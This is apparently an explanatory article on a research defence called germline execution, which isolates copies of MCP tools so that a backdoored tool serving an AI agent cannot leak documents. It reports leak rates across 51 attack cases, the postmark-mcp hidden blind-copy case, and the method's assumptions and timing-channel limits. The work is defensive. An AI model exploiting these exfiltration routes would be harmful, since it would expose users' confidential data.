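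In slightly simplified notation, the researchers prove that the requests a destination $d$ receives from a release $r$ depend on five things:

$$\text{requests}(d) = F_r(m,\, X_d,\, s_d,\, \tau,\, R_d)$$

- $m$ is the public information about the call, such as the tool's name and arguments.
- $X_d$ is the contents of the documents that $d$ may see.
- $s_d$ is the stored information available to the copy that serves $d$.
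- $\tau$ is the clock time and random seed that the broker supplies.
- $R_d$ is the set of rules and recorded replies that determines how the broker answers the copy's requests.

The function $F_r$ can be any program, including one with a backdoor. Since $F_r$ doesn't take the contents of other documents as input, they can't affect what $d$ receives.

The broker has to decide which copies to make before any code reads the documents. If it made a copy only when the tool tried to contact a destination, the arrival of a request could itself reveal something about the data. In a test, the destination recovered all 64 bits of a secret under that design and none under germline execution.

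### What the tests of germline execution found

The researchers ran each of the main experiment's 51 attack cases three times. They placed unique random strings in the protected data and searched for them in everything that left the system. Each of the first four defences in the table includes the ones above it. The fifth is a weakened version of germline execution (an ablation), used to test whether giving different copies different data matters.

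| Defence | Attack runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| **Signature check and pinned publisher key** | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| **Sensitivity labels on the tool's replies** | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
| **Restrictions on files and destinations** | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| **A new process for every call** | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| **Germline execution with one copy that receives all the data** | 9 of 153 (5.9%) |
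| **Full germline execution** | 0 of 153 |

Starting a new process for every call removes most of what a backdoor gains by keeping old data, but the tool can still mix documents from the same call, as it can in the ablation. The full system also prevented leaks in all 91 generated variants and in the matched comparison with MCPGuard-Dynamic, where the backdoor kept personnel data for a later request.

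The researchers wrote the attacks for the main experiment themselves, and their search could have missed a string in an encoding it didn't recognize. The proof covers any encoding, which makes the zero result more convincing. But the proof describes an idealized system, and the tests can only partly confirm that the prototype matches it.

Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process for each call. Each additional copy added delay, and a call with three copies took 97 milliseconds. Of the 33 harmless calls in the test session, 31 needed only one copy, though a company with more complicated permissions could need more copies.

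The system also ran four official MCP servers without changes to their code. In 780 calls, their output matched their output without protection, apart from the current time. The median delay rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, depending on the tool. The added delay is noticeable in a program that makes thousands of calls, but small compared with the time a language model usually takes to respond.

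Germline execution often prevents a leak without revealing that the tool has a backdoor. The broker can find a suspicious difference only by comparing requests from two copies of the tool, and most calls need just one copy. In the matched comparison, germline execution blocked the leak but produced no evidence against the tool. A company could therefore keep using a malicious tool for months and remain exposed to any harm that germline execution doesn't prevent.

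### Assumptions and harms outside its scope

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| **Copies can communicate only through the broker** | A copy could pass protected data to another copy or straight to the network |
| **The germline has never held user data** | Every copy would inherit that data |
| **The operating system's kernel, the broker and the signature check work correctly** | A bug could let a request from the wrong copy through |
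| **The labels and permissions are correct** | The outside service could receive a salary sheet that somebody had labelled as an invoice |
| **Tool arguments and document names contain no secrets** | Every copy receives them, so any destination could learn them |
| **The system treats a service's reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the service may receive** | A service could return old confidential data that the system then treated as public |

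Correct labels may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. The test environment was a single user's home directory, small enough for the researchers to check every flow of data. A large company would have to label millions of documents and keep the permissions up to date.

The guarantee also does not cover timing, so a copy could in principle convey information through when it acts. Running the copies one after another reduced one such channel from around 40 bits per second to at most 0.61 bits per second.

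Aun and colleagues designed the system to prevent disclosure, so it doesn't stop a tool from giving false answers, deleting files it is allowed to change or placing an unwanted order. Preventing these actions requires separate controls, such as permissions that forbid deletion or a rule requiring the user to confirm each payment.

The extra blind-copy address in postmark-mcp also falls partly outside the guarantee. Postmark was allowed to see the email, and the attacker's address wasn't confidential, so the altered request gave Postmark nothing it wasn't allowed to have. The proof covers what reaches Postmark's service, but not where the service sends it next. The broker sends every request itself, so it would be a good place to compare the recipients with those in the agent's call.

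Remote tools get less protection because the user's system can't copy a process on someone else's server. Germline execution can only control what the user sends them and label their replies. In one test, a remote tool returned confidential data from an earlier call, and cautious labels on its replies kept the data from reaching a public website. The same labels also blocked three public posts by a harmless remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.
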